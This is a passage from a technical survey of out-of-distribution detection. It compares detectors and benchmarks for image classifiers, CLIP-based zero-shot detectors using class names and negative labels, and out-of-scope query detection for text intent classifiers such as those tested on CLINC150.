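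No detector had an FPR95 below 64.4% on these images with any of the eight classifiers. With 655 images, sampling error is at most about ±4 points, so the small sample does not explain the result. The images are hard partly because they were selected from those that had misled the people who labelled ImageNet. The training images were labelled through a similar process and probably contain similar mistakes. If so, some classifiers have learned from mislabelled images of fish, and a detector that accepts another such image is consistent with the training data.

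Older test sets are much easier. With EVA02-L, a large transformer, the best detector for each set had an FPR95 of 1.2% on plants from iNaturalist, 16.9% on NINCO and 48.2% on the hardest of 14 older sets. The average over the 14 was 21.2%, compared with 57.1% for a ResNet-50. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results, which an operator can't do.

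### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 in 2023 because researchers were using different data sets and sometimes tuning detectors on the test images. The benchmark specifies which images to use for each purpose.

| ID set | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
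| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | a separate part of OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs. The OOD images used for tuning share no classes with the OOD test images. Tuning also uses separate ID images, such as 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a public ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy.

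The table shows their AUROC (%) for the main detectors. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| k-NN distance | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
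| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH had the highest AUROC in both ImageNet columns but the lowest on CIFAR-10, where k-NN distance did best. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with a classifier trained using AugMix, a form of data augmentation.

The benchmark leaves out flows, diffusion models and other generative detectors because it is meant for settings where there is already a classifier to protect. Zhang and colleagues add that generative detectors need their own architectures and training, had not been shown to work at ImageNet scale, and were generally less competitive. The 21 detectors of Rozumnyi and colleagues include no flows or diffusion models either. Ding and colleagues have since trained a diffusion model on ImageNet embeddings in minutes, which weakens the argument about scale, but the large comparison tables do not yet include such models.

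### Why the rankings disagree

ASH fell from first on ImageNet in 2023 to last in 2025, while Mahalanobis distance rose from last to above average. Müller and Hein used the same five ImageNet OOD sets as OpenOOD, so the test sets do not explain these changes.

The apparent disagreement about k-NN distance and maximum softmax probability comes from the mix of near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. In 2023, softmax was better on near-OOD images and k-NN was better on far-OOD images. The same is true across the 44 classifiers, where near-OOD FPR95, where lower is better, averaged 65.6% for softmax and 69.5% for k-NN. The 2025 ranking puts k-NN ahead because it averages two near-OOD sets with three far-OOD sets.

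The rankings of ASH and Mahalanobis distance differ mainly because of the classifier. Only four of the 44 classifiers are ResNets, and Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that ASH did much worse on transformers. Rankings can also reverse between networks with the same architecture, as they do for two of the ResNet-50 models in Müller and Hein's comparison. The table gives the average FPR95 (%) over the five OOD sets.

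| Detector | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training, 78.7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 95.5 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| k-NN distance | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| ASH | 80.3 | 40.6 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance is the best of all 16 detectors on the first network and the worst on the second, where ASH is the best. Mahalanobis distance with unit-length embeddings is never far from the best, which helps an operator who can't test every combination.

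*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. In an analysis of variance, the type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of training method and detector explained 21%, far more than the training method or the detector did alone.

ASH and two related methods, SCALE and ReAct, had their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. These methods depend on how strongly individual features respond, which newer training methods change. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 models, so these methods can remain a good choice for a ResNet-50. For heavily customized training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such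 as k-NN and relative Mahalanobis distance, because their results vary less.

Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection in this study. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then fell slightly as better training methods raised accuracy further.

### What the two metrics hide

The choice of metric can also change the ranking. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L, the energy score has a better FPR95 than maximum softmax probability (67.2% against 70.5%) but a worse AUROC (68.9% against 74.4%). For only two of the eight classifiers was a single detector best on both metrics.

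Neither metric shows which ID images a detector rejects. Krumpl and colleagues therefore computed AUROC separately for ID images that the classifier labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly. Maximum softmax probability separated correctly labelled images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but incorrectly labelled ones with only 67.7%. For k-NN distance, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%.

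Softmax loses much of its score by rejecting in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier gets wrong. An OOD benchmark counts these rejections as failures, but they are useful to an operator who wants to stop wrong answers. At separating correct from incorrect answers on ID images, softmax scored 84.8% and k-NN distance 63.2%.

### Familiar objects in the foreign images

Many OOD test sets include images of objects from the ID classes. A photograph in a scene dataset, for example, may show a bench or a car, either of which could be an ID class. Suppose 20 of 100 images labeled OOD show ID objects. A perfect detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images will accept about 19 of those 20. Its measured FPR95 will be about 19%, even though it rejected every image that was truly OOD.

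This problem led Bitterwolf and colleagues to build NINCO. They also drew 400 images from each of 11 existing OOD sets and removed those that showed ImageNet-1K objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full sets with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best detector for each.

| OOD set | Images left out of 400 | FPR95 on the full set (%) | FPR95 on the cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
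| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Species | 172 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Places | 153 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

Over all 11 sets, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned samples are small, but for Places the sampling error is about five points either way, far less than the 16-point drop. Nearly half of the apparent errors of a strong modern classifier on these sets may therefore come from faults in the test data.

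Contamination also affects comparisons between detectors because it penalizes those that correctly recognise ID objects. Müller and Hein report that scaling embeddings to unit length lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance by an average of 7.6 points over the five OpenOOD sets, but by 10.9 points on NINCO alone.

### A different source or different content?

A detector may also separate two data sets by differences in sharpness, framing or compression, which can arise when the ID and OOD photographs come from different websites. It then responds to covariate shift, although the test is supposed to measure semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because the images contain obvious artefacts that make them trivial to detect. Their near-OOD sets are meant to limit such differences. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection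 of tiny images.

ImageNet-OOD is a larger attempt to solve this problem, with about 31,800 images from 637 classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. To minimize covariate shift, its creators took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K (*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). People then checked the images for ID objects.

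The best detector's FPR95, averaged over the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, is 36.6% on ImageNet-OOD and 27.9% on NINCO, whose images come from a different source. The difference in source could explain the gap, but so could the different classes in the two sets. Fi-ImageNet-1k controls the source more strictly, since its images come from the ImageNet-1K validation set.

### Encoders that already know the foreign classes

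Taking out-of-distribution images from ImageNet-21K creates another problem, because many modern encoders were pretrained on that dataset before being fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. These encoders have already been trained on the 980 classes in SSB-hard and the 637 classes in ImageNet-OOD, even though the classifier's labels don't include them.

Müller and Hein tested several architectures with and without this pretraining. The table gives the average FPR95 (%) over the five OOD sets.

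| Classifier | Softmax, without | Softmax, with | Unit-length Mahalanobis, without | Unit-length Mahalanobis, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 24.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 62.4 | 43.4 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 59.7 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 32.5 |

Pretraining lowers the error of both Mahalanobis distance and softmax, but Mahalanobis distance has the lower error with or without it. Pretraining therefore explains much of the progress since 2023, but not why unit-length Mahalanobis distance is ahead.

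Knowing the exact test classes is probably only part of the benefit. For unit-length Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B, pretraining lowered FPR95 by 12.9 points on the near-OOD sets and by 13.8 points on the far-OOD sets, which do not come from ImageNet-21K. A broad education may simply help an encoder tell more things apart. (The far-OOD sets may still contain many of the same plants and objects.)

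Whether this makes a benchmark unfair depends on what one wants to know. An operator who downloads a classifier pretrained on other objects as well can expect it to detect those objects well in service. But the results are too optimistic for things absent from the encoder's training data, such as a new product or a rare defect. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by using only models trained on ImageNet-1K.

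### Tuning on the test data

Researchers fit the weights of some detectors to examples of OOD images. As a precaution, they usually fit the weights on one half of an OOD set and test on the other half. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that this precaution is inadequate, because a detector can learn to recognise that particular set instead of OOD images in general.

One study fitted a linear score to the embeddings of 11 ImageNet classifiers, using ID and OOD images. The OOD images used for fitting either included half of the set that supplied the test images or came only from other OOD sets. The study repeated the experiment with six architectures trained on CIFAR-100 and compared the AUROC (%) with that of a detector that needs no OOD images.

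| ID set | Fitted on half of the test set's source | Fitted on other OOD sets | No fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 98.9 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.8 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting the detector disappears when it is tested on a new OOD set. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse than the unfitted one on a new OOD set, although the usual test suggests a gain of nearly 14 points.

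The detector without fitting combines the same two quantities as MahaVar:

score(z) = log Var_c[M_c(ẑ)] − log min_c M_c(ẑ)

It has no weight to tune, and it beat Mahalanobis distance with unit-length embeddings on 16 of the 17 classifiers and architectures.

Lee and Kang trace the false gain to information about individual classes. Suppose all the images in an OOD set show plants and lie closest to the class "daisy". A score fitted on half the set can then reject images near "daisy", which works on the other half but not on vehicles from a different OOD set. To test this, they fitted scores to an image's distances from all the class means, once with the distances in a fixed class order and once with them sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same distances but hides which class each one belongs to. The false gain was larger with the fixed order on every classifier.

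Tuning a single number can be harmless. Choosing MahaVar's weight on OpenOOD's separate tuning images, as Kim and Yoon did, produced no false gain on either ID set. Choosing it on half of the data from the test set's own source added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The best results in the 2018 Mahalanobis paper are more doubtful because they use a weighted sum of layer scores, with separate weights for each OOD set.

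### Full-spectrum testing

In the standard benchmark, all ID test images look much like the training images. OpenOOD's full-spectrum version adds ID images with a changed appearance and still counts them as ID. For ImageNet, these come from three sets:

- ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, with the same kinds of object in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the same classes

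The OOD images stay the same. A detector that reacts to any unfamiliar appearance now makes more mistakes, because it rejects blurred images of dogs along with objects from classes it wasn't trained on.

Most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 76.0% to 60.8% for maximum softmax probability with the standard ResNet-50. MOS, a training method that groups the classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

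Training with AugMix also helped, raising the full-spectrum result of SHE, a detector based on stored feature patterns, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best near-OOD result in the study. Softmax gained only 2.4 points.

Part of the loss reflects how difficult the images are for the classifier. The standard ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test images but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum ID images, so a detector that accepted all of these ID images would let through a wrong answer on nearly half of them. Full-spectrum AUROC is therefore a poor guide for anyone who, like Guérin and colleagues, judges a detector by whether it stops the classifier's wrong answers.

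## What changes when the model matches images to text?

The detectors compared so far need in-distribution images to train a classifier, fit a Gaussian or fill a bank of stored features. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets an operator build a detector from a list of class names alone.

### Class names in place of training images

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions. In each batch, training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions. A photograph of a cat therefore ends up closer to "a photo of a cat" than to "a photo of a dog".

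To classify images, the user puts each class name into a short sentence, called a prompt, and embeds it. The resulting vector, called a text prototype, replaces the mean of the class's training embeddings. CLIP assigns each image to the class with the most similar prototype. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example images.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this classifier into a detector. If s_i is the cosine similarity between an image and the prototype of class i, their maximum concept matching (MCM) score for K classes is

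score = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

where τ is a temperature, set to 1 in most of their experiments. For unit-length vectors, s_i = 1 − d_i²/2, where d_i is the distance from the image to the prototype. The factor exp(1/τ) then cancels, which leaves

score = max_i exp(−d_i²/2τ) / [exp(−d₁²/2τ) + … + exp(−d_K²/2τ)]

MCM is therefore a softmax over distances to text prototypes. It is also the class probability given by Gaussians centred on the prototypes, each with variance τ in every direction. As with any softmax, the image's overall distance from the prototypes cancels out.

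Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, and CLIP receives a cat and an aeroplane.

| Image | Cosine with "cat", "dog", "bird" | Highest cosine | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.352 | 0.999 |
| Aeroplane (OOD) | 0.25, 0.24, 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.339 | 0.844 |

The aeroplane's highest cosine is above the cat's, but MCM ranks the two correctly at both temperatures. When τ is 1, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, so the MCM score is close to (1/K) · (1 + highest cosine − average cosine). The cat scores higher because its highest cosine exceeds its average by 0.057, compared with 0.017 for the aeroplane.

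Ming and colleagues observed in real data that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to all the class names. On ImageNet-1K, using the highest cosine alone gave an average FPR95 of 69.1% over four OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), while MCM, which applies softmax to the cosines, gave 42.7%. Softmax helps here because CLIP's cosines are so close together, whereas it often hurts detection in an ordinary classifier, where training has already pushed the logits far apart.

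*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses MCM as its standard score for medical images and notes that the temperature depends on the dataset. An operator who has only class names has no data for finding the best temperature.

MCM does best when the in-distribution classes cover a narrow range. It accepted 0.08% of out-of-distribution images when those classes were car models, 1.9% when they were types of food, and 32.6% when they were 100 ImageNet classes.

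### Adding words for what lies outside

MCM compares an image only with the names of ID classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added 10,000 words for other things, called negative labels. Their method, NegLabel, selects them from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database:

1. Embed every candidate word and every ID class name with CLIP's text encoder.
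2. Compute the distance from each word to all the class names, and take the fifth percentile of these distances. This is close to the distance to the nearest class name, but a few unusual names cannot distort it.
3. Keep the 10,000 words for which this value is largest.

The score is A / (A + B), where A is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the ID names, B is the same sum over the negative labels, and τ = 0.01. In the example, if "aircraft" is the only negative label and has a cosine of 0.29 to the aeroplane and 0.15 to the cat, the aeroplane's score is 0.14, compared with 0.84 under MCM. The cat's score stays at almost exactly 1.

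Summing over the ID names also means that similar classes, such as husky and malamute, can share the probability without lowering the score.

More negative labels make ID and OOD images easier to separate, just as more tosses make a biased coin easier to detect. Suppose an ID image has a 1% chance of matching each negative label and an OOD image has a 2% chance. With 100 independent labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1 and 1.4, so the two kinds of image overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so they barely overlap.

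The argument relies on OOD images matching the added words more often than ID images do, and on the words supplying independent evidence. Both assumptions weaken as the list grows, because later words are closer to the ID classes or overlap with earlier words. Average FPR95 was 36.1% with 1,000 added words, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. With 10,000 words picked at random, it was 34.7%. Jiang and colleagues split the added words into 100 groups, score each group separately and average the scores to reduce the effect of a word that happens to match an ID image.

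NegLabel did best on the plants of iNaturalist, probably because WordNet contains many plant names. Its FPR95 was 1.9% there and 43.6% on Textures.

The selection rule also makes near-OOD images harder to detect, because it removes the words closest to the ID classes, which are the words that would describe those images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such rules represent the relationships between words inaccurately, and corrects for the bias that unreliable negative labels introduce.

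### Labels that change during use

A fixed list cannot anticipate every foreign input, so newer methods adjust the detector as unlabelled images arrive. AdaNeg, from 2024, keeps the words fixed but stores embeddings of test images that look foreign. CoEvo, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, updates both the words and the stored images. For each new image it does the following:

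1. It computes one score from the words and another from the stored images, and combines them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.
2. It compares the result with a threshold that splits the test scores into two compact groups. Images near the threshold change nothing.
3. If the image looks clearly foreign, CoEvo adds the five unused words most similar to it to the negative labels. If it looks clearly ID, it adds the five least similar words.
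4. It stores the image's embedding under the best-matching ID class or negative label, with at most ten per entry.
5. It computes both scores again and swaps the weights, so that the stored images now count for 0.8.

Average FPR95 on the four sets was 25.0% with no updates, 21.8% with only the words updated, 17.4% with only the stored images updated, and 10.2% with both updated. Much of the gain comes from the stored images, which serve as a reference bank that the detector labels itself.

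The gain also depends on the proportion of out-of-distribution images. With equal numbers of ImageNet and SUN images, CoEvo had an FPR95 of 5.3% and NegLabel 21.6%. With 100 ImageNet images for every SUN image, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%, so CoEvo's lead fell from 16 points to 5. The second comparison is rough because it used only 100 SUN images, but it is closer to the conditions of a service that receives mostly in-scope images.

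All the foreign images in this test came from one set, which makes adaptation easier. After a few hundred landscapes, the detector has stored what a landscape looks like. In a real service, the next foreign image may look nothing like the earlier ones.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP places images and text in the same space but in separate regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Jiang and colleagues cite typical cosines of about 0.3 for an image with a matching text and 0.1 for an unrelated pair. These correspond to angles of about 73° and 84°, so even a good match is closer to a right angle than to perfect alignment.

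Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that text embeddings are therefore in the wrong place to serve as class prototypes. They first ask where the prototypes would lie if one could train them on labelled images. The answer is a weighted sum of image embeddings, with positive weights for images of the class and negative weights for the others. The best prototypes thus lie in the subspace that the image embeddings span. A text embedding r usually has a part outside that subspace, so its squared distance from the best prototype is at least

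2 · (1 − ‖r_S‖)

where r_S is the part of r inside the subspace. If r_S has length 0.8, for example, the squared distance is at least 0.4.

The proof is correct, but it does not show that the gap harms detection. The part of r outside the subspace is orthogonal to every image embedding in it, so it adds nothing to their cosines with r. The bound also falls to zero once the image embeddings span the whole space, which can happen with as few as 512 images for a common version of CLIP. Text prototypes may still point in the wrong direction within the subspace, but the bound does not measure that.

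Hu and colleagues start with NegLabel's text embeddings as prototypes and move them towards the images that arrive. They use images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 to adjust the in-distribution prototypes, and images with a score of at most 0.05 to adjust the negative ones. Because the images have no labels, they use CLIP's class probabilities instead, and they make smaller adjustments as more images arrive.

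The table compares the methods with ImageNet-1K as ID. The near-OOD and far-OOD sets are those of OpenOOD, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | FPR95, four usual sets | FPR95, near-OOD | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 84.8 |
| NegLabel | 25.4 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 94.9 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 18.9 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 96.4 |
| CoEvo | 10.2 | 64.6 | 75.4 | 96.5 |
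| Learned prototypes (Hu and colleagues) | 12.8 | 52.9 | 85.8 | 97.7 |

CoEvo is the best on the four usual sets, but on near-OOD images its AUROC is about the same as NegLabel's and slightly below the 76.0% that maximum softmax probability reached with an ordinary ResNet-50 in OpenOOD. The learned prototypes gain about ten points on near-OOD images. A likely reason is that the prototypes can move to where these images lie, even though NegLabel's selection rule had excluded the words for them.

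### How much of the advantage comes from text?

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with two classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. CLIP used the ID class names and an equal number of prompts for unrelated things. Its average FPR95 was 32.9% with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The best classifier result was 52.6%, from a ResNet-50 using the maximum logit. CLIP had no clear lead on Textures, where it accepted 47.4% of the images and the ResNet-50 with ODIN accepted 47.0%.

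They attribute the advantage to CLIP's representation of meaning across images and text. But CLIP's image encoder was also trained on about 300 times as many images as the classifiers were, and the study includes no image-only detector that uses the same encoder. It also omits k-NN and Mahalanobis distance.

Earlier experiments with a shared encoder help to separate the two explanations. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of labelled ImageNet images. With the energy score, its FPR95 was 35.9%, better than MCM's 42.7%. MCM needs only class names, which saves the operator from collecting labelled images, but it does not detect out-of-distribution inputs better than a classifier trained on such images.

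Negative labels seem to improve detection further. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, FPR95 was 39.9% with the energy score and 42.2% with k-NN distance, while NegLabel reached 25.4% without any ID images. An image-only detector can't use knowledge of what lies outside the scope in a comparable way unless someone supplies out-of-distribution images.

In the same comparison, Mahalanobis distance accepted 98.9% of out-of-distribution images. This result is little evidence about the effect of training with text, because Müller and Hein greatly improved Mahalanobis detection on a classifier with CLIP pretraining by scaling its embeddings to unit length.

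Text also makes a detector less sensitive to changes in style. Hu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 27.4% for NegLabel when the ID images were sketches of ImageNet objects, only two points worse than with ordinary photographs. The rate was 43.2% with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

### Sensitivity to wording

A detector built from text prompts is sensitive to their wording. Lee, Cao and colleagues replaced words in the in-distribution prompts with synonyms, paraphrased whole prompts and changed their structure. AUROC tended to fall more when the new prompts were further from the originals in CLIP's text space, with a correlation of about −0.42. Distance therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so an operator cannot rely on it to predict which wording will fail. Blur and most kinds of image noise had much less effect than changes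 to the prompts.

Negative labels can also be too broad. When the ID classes were pet breeds, adding "a photo of a pet" as a prompt for OOD images made detection much worse. The same happened with food, birds and dogs. A broad label fits every ID image, so it lowers the scores of images the detector should accept.

One precaution is to average the embeddings of several prompts for each class. With a larger CLIP model, Ming and colleagues used five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", followed by the class name. This lowered FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2%, and the five templates did slightly better than a set of 80. The operator computes the average once, so it adds no computation per image.

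Averaging does not help when a class name is ambiguous. ImageNet's original list has two classes called "crane", the bird and the machine, and the bare name gives both the same prototype. If only the bird were in scope, that prototype would give the detector no basis for rejecting images of the machine.

### Asking a chat model for names

Multimodal chat models accept images as well as text, so they could suggest more relevant negative labels than a dictionary search. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MM-OOD, a method in which the chat model LLaVA names possible foreign classes before the detector goes into use. CLIP then scores the test images, so LLaVA never classifies a particular image as foreign or not.

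For near-OOD detection, MM-OOD gives LLaVA a typical image of each ID class and prompts it to suggest things that look similar but belong to other classes. The prompt includes examples, such as a grey wolf or a red panda for a husky. For far-OOD detection, using ID images produced suggestions too close to the known classes, so MM-OOD instead groups the classes into broad categories and proposes a name far from each. It then generates an image from that name and gives the image to LLaVA to obtain the final name.

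Xu and colleagues' method had an average FPR95 of 4.5% across two tests, one with 10 ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar classes as OOD, and one with the roles reversed. MCM had 7.4%, and EOE, an earlier method that asks a language model for possible OOD class names without showing it images, had 6.7%. When Xu and colleagues gave CLIP the true names of the OOD classes, FPR95 fell to 0.2%. On these images, CLIP can tell the classes apart almost perfectly, so the detector's errors come mostly from not having the right names.

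Suggesting the right names is much harder when the ID classes cover a broad range. With all of ImageNet-1K as ID, MM-OOD's FPR95 was between 57% and 60%, well above MCM's 42.7%. On bird species, the names MM-OOD suggested did barely better than random words from WordNet (3.9% against 4.3%).

An operator could also ask a chat model whether an image shows any of the listed classes, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The MM-OOD results do not show how well this would work, because they measure only the quality of the suggested names.

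### What is foreign to a model trained on the web?

CLIP's training data probably included many of the objects that these tests treat as OOD, along with their names. Ming and colleagues, and later Miyai and colleagues, therefore count an image as OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user names. A photograph of a wolf is OOD for a detector of dog breeds but not for a detector of wild animals, even though both use the same copy of CLIP.

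An operator can therefore change the set of in-distribution classes quickly, without retraining the model or collecting images. They add a class by supplying its name and remove one by deleting its name, which can then serve as a negative label.

But the tests then measure whether CLIP can recognise things it learned in training but the user left out of the scope, not things it never learned. WordNet may have no word for a newly designed machine part, for example, and the part's embedding may lie close to an ID name by accident. ID classes present the same difficulty when the scope is specialised, because a technical name that was rare on the web gives a poor prototype. In both cases, the operator needs example images.

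## How well are out-of-scope questions recognised in text?

Text detectors easily recognise a message from a different kind of source, such as a film review sent to a banking assistant. They are much less reliable when a user raises a familiar subject but asks for something the assistant can't do. Real users are more likely to send this second kind of message.

### Intent classification and CLINC150

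Many assistants sort each message into one of a fixed list of requests, called intents, such as checking a balance or transferring money. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, as it is now called, a set of 23,700 short queries for testing whether such a classifier detects messages that fit no intent.

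The CLINC150 dataset has 22,500 in-scope queries, covering 150 intents in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 queries are out of scope, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", and 1,000 of these are for testing. Crowd workers wrote both kinds of query in the same style, so style does little to distinguish them. Even when Larson and colleagues designed prompts to produce out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the queries they collected were out of scope.

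BERT, a pretrained text encoder, learned "out of scope" as a 151st class from 100 examples. It then classified 96.9% of the in-scope queries correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. A threshold on its softmax probability raised the share recognised to 52.3%. With 250 out-of-scope training examples, the best system recognised 66.0%.

The choice of threshold probably explains part of this poor result. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best overall on validation data with 3,000 in-scope queries and 100 out-of-scope ones. If every query counts equally, rejecting 5% of the in-scope queries loses up to 150 correct answers and gains at most 100. The best threshold on such data therefore accepts many out-of-scope queries.

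### From a sentence to one vector

The distance and retrieval methods need one vector per sentence, but a transformer produces a vector for every token at every layer. There are three common ways to choose or combine them:

- Take the vector of a special marker that BERT-like models place before the sentence. These models let every token draw on all the others, so this vector can reflect the whole sentence.
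- Average the vectors of all the tokens.
- Take the vector of the last token. Models such as LLaMA read from left to right, so only the last token can draw on everything before it.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found almost no difference between the first two with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The choice of layer from which the embeddings were taken mattered more. Their fine-tuned classifier had an extra layer between the encoder and the logits. On one pair of data sets, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 28.5% with embeddings from before that layer and 37.3% with embeddings from after it.

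Once each sentence has a vector, the scores work as they do for images, except that the classes are intents and the training sentences form the reference bank. The usual cosine score is the highest cosine similarity to any stored sentence, which gives the same ranking as k-NN distance with k = 1. Uppaal and colleagues found that k = 1 worked best for text, though larger values did almost as well until k reached the number of stored examples per class.

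### Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained several models on the in-scope queries of CLINC150 and compared detectors that need no out-of-scope examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model and score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, maximum softmax | 91.5 | 43.9 |
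| Likelihood ratio between two language models | 91.4 | 39.9 |
| BERT, Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, maximum softmax | 97.1 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 7.3 |

At the threshold used for FPR95, even the simple word-count model detects 56% of the out-of-scope queries. In the 2019 study, a word-count classifier with a threshold detected 18%, which suggests that the study's threshold partly explains its low detection rate.

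Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success of Mahalanobis distance to how fine-tuning arranges the embeddings. It gathers each intent's embeddings tightly around their mean and places the means almost at right angles to one another. The 150 means span at most 150 directions, so in-scope embeddings hardly vary in the other directions. Out-of-scope embeddings do vary there, which makes their Mahalanobis distances large. With CIFAR-100 images, such low-variance directions had mostly added noise.

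Some of the remaining errors are faults in the data. For example, CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope although the dataset has a weather intent. Other errors come from out-of-scope requests that are closely related to a supported intent. The detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because the assistant has an intent for sending text messages.

### Unfamiliar style or unfamiliar classes

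In CLINC150, out-of-scope questions have the same style as in-scope ones but make different requests. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared this kind of shift with changes in style or domain. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the ID text and rejected inputs with high perplexity. They also fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size and used its maximum softmax probability as the score. The table shows the AUROC (%) for four of their 14 ID/OOD dataset pairs.

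| ID text | OOD text | Perplexity | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Five categories of news | 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four categories from Wikipedia | Ten other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 |
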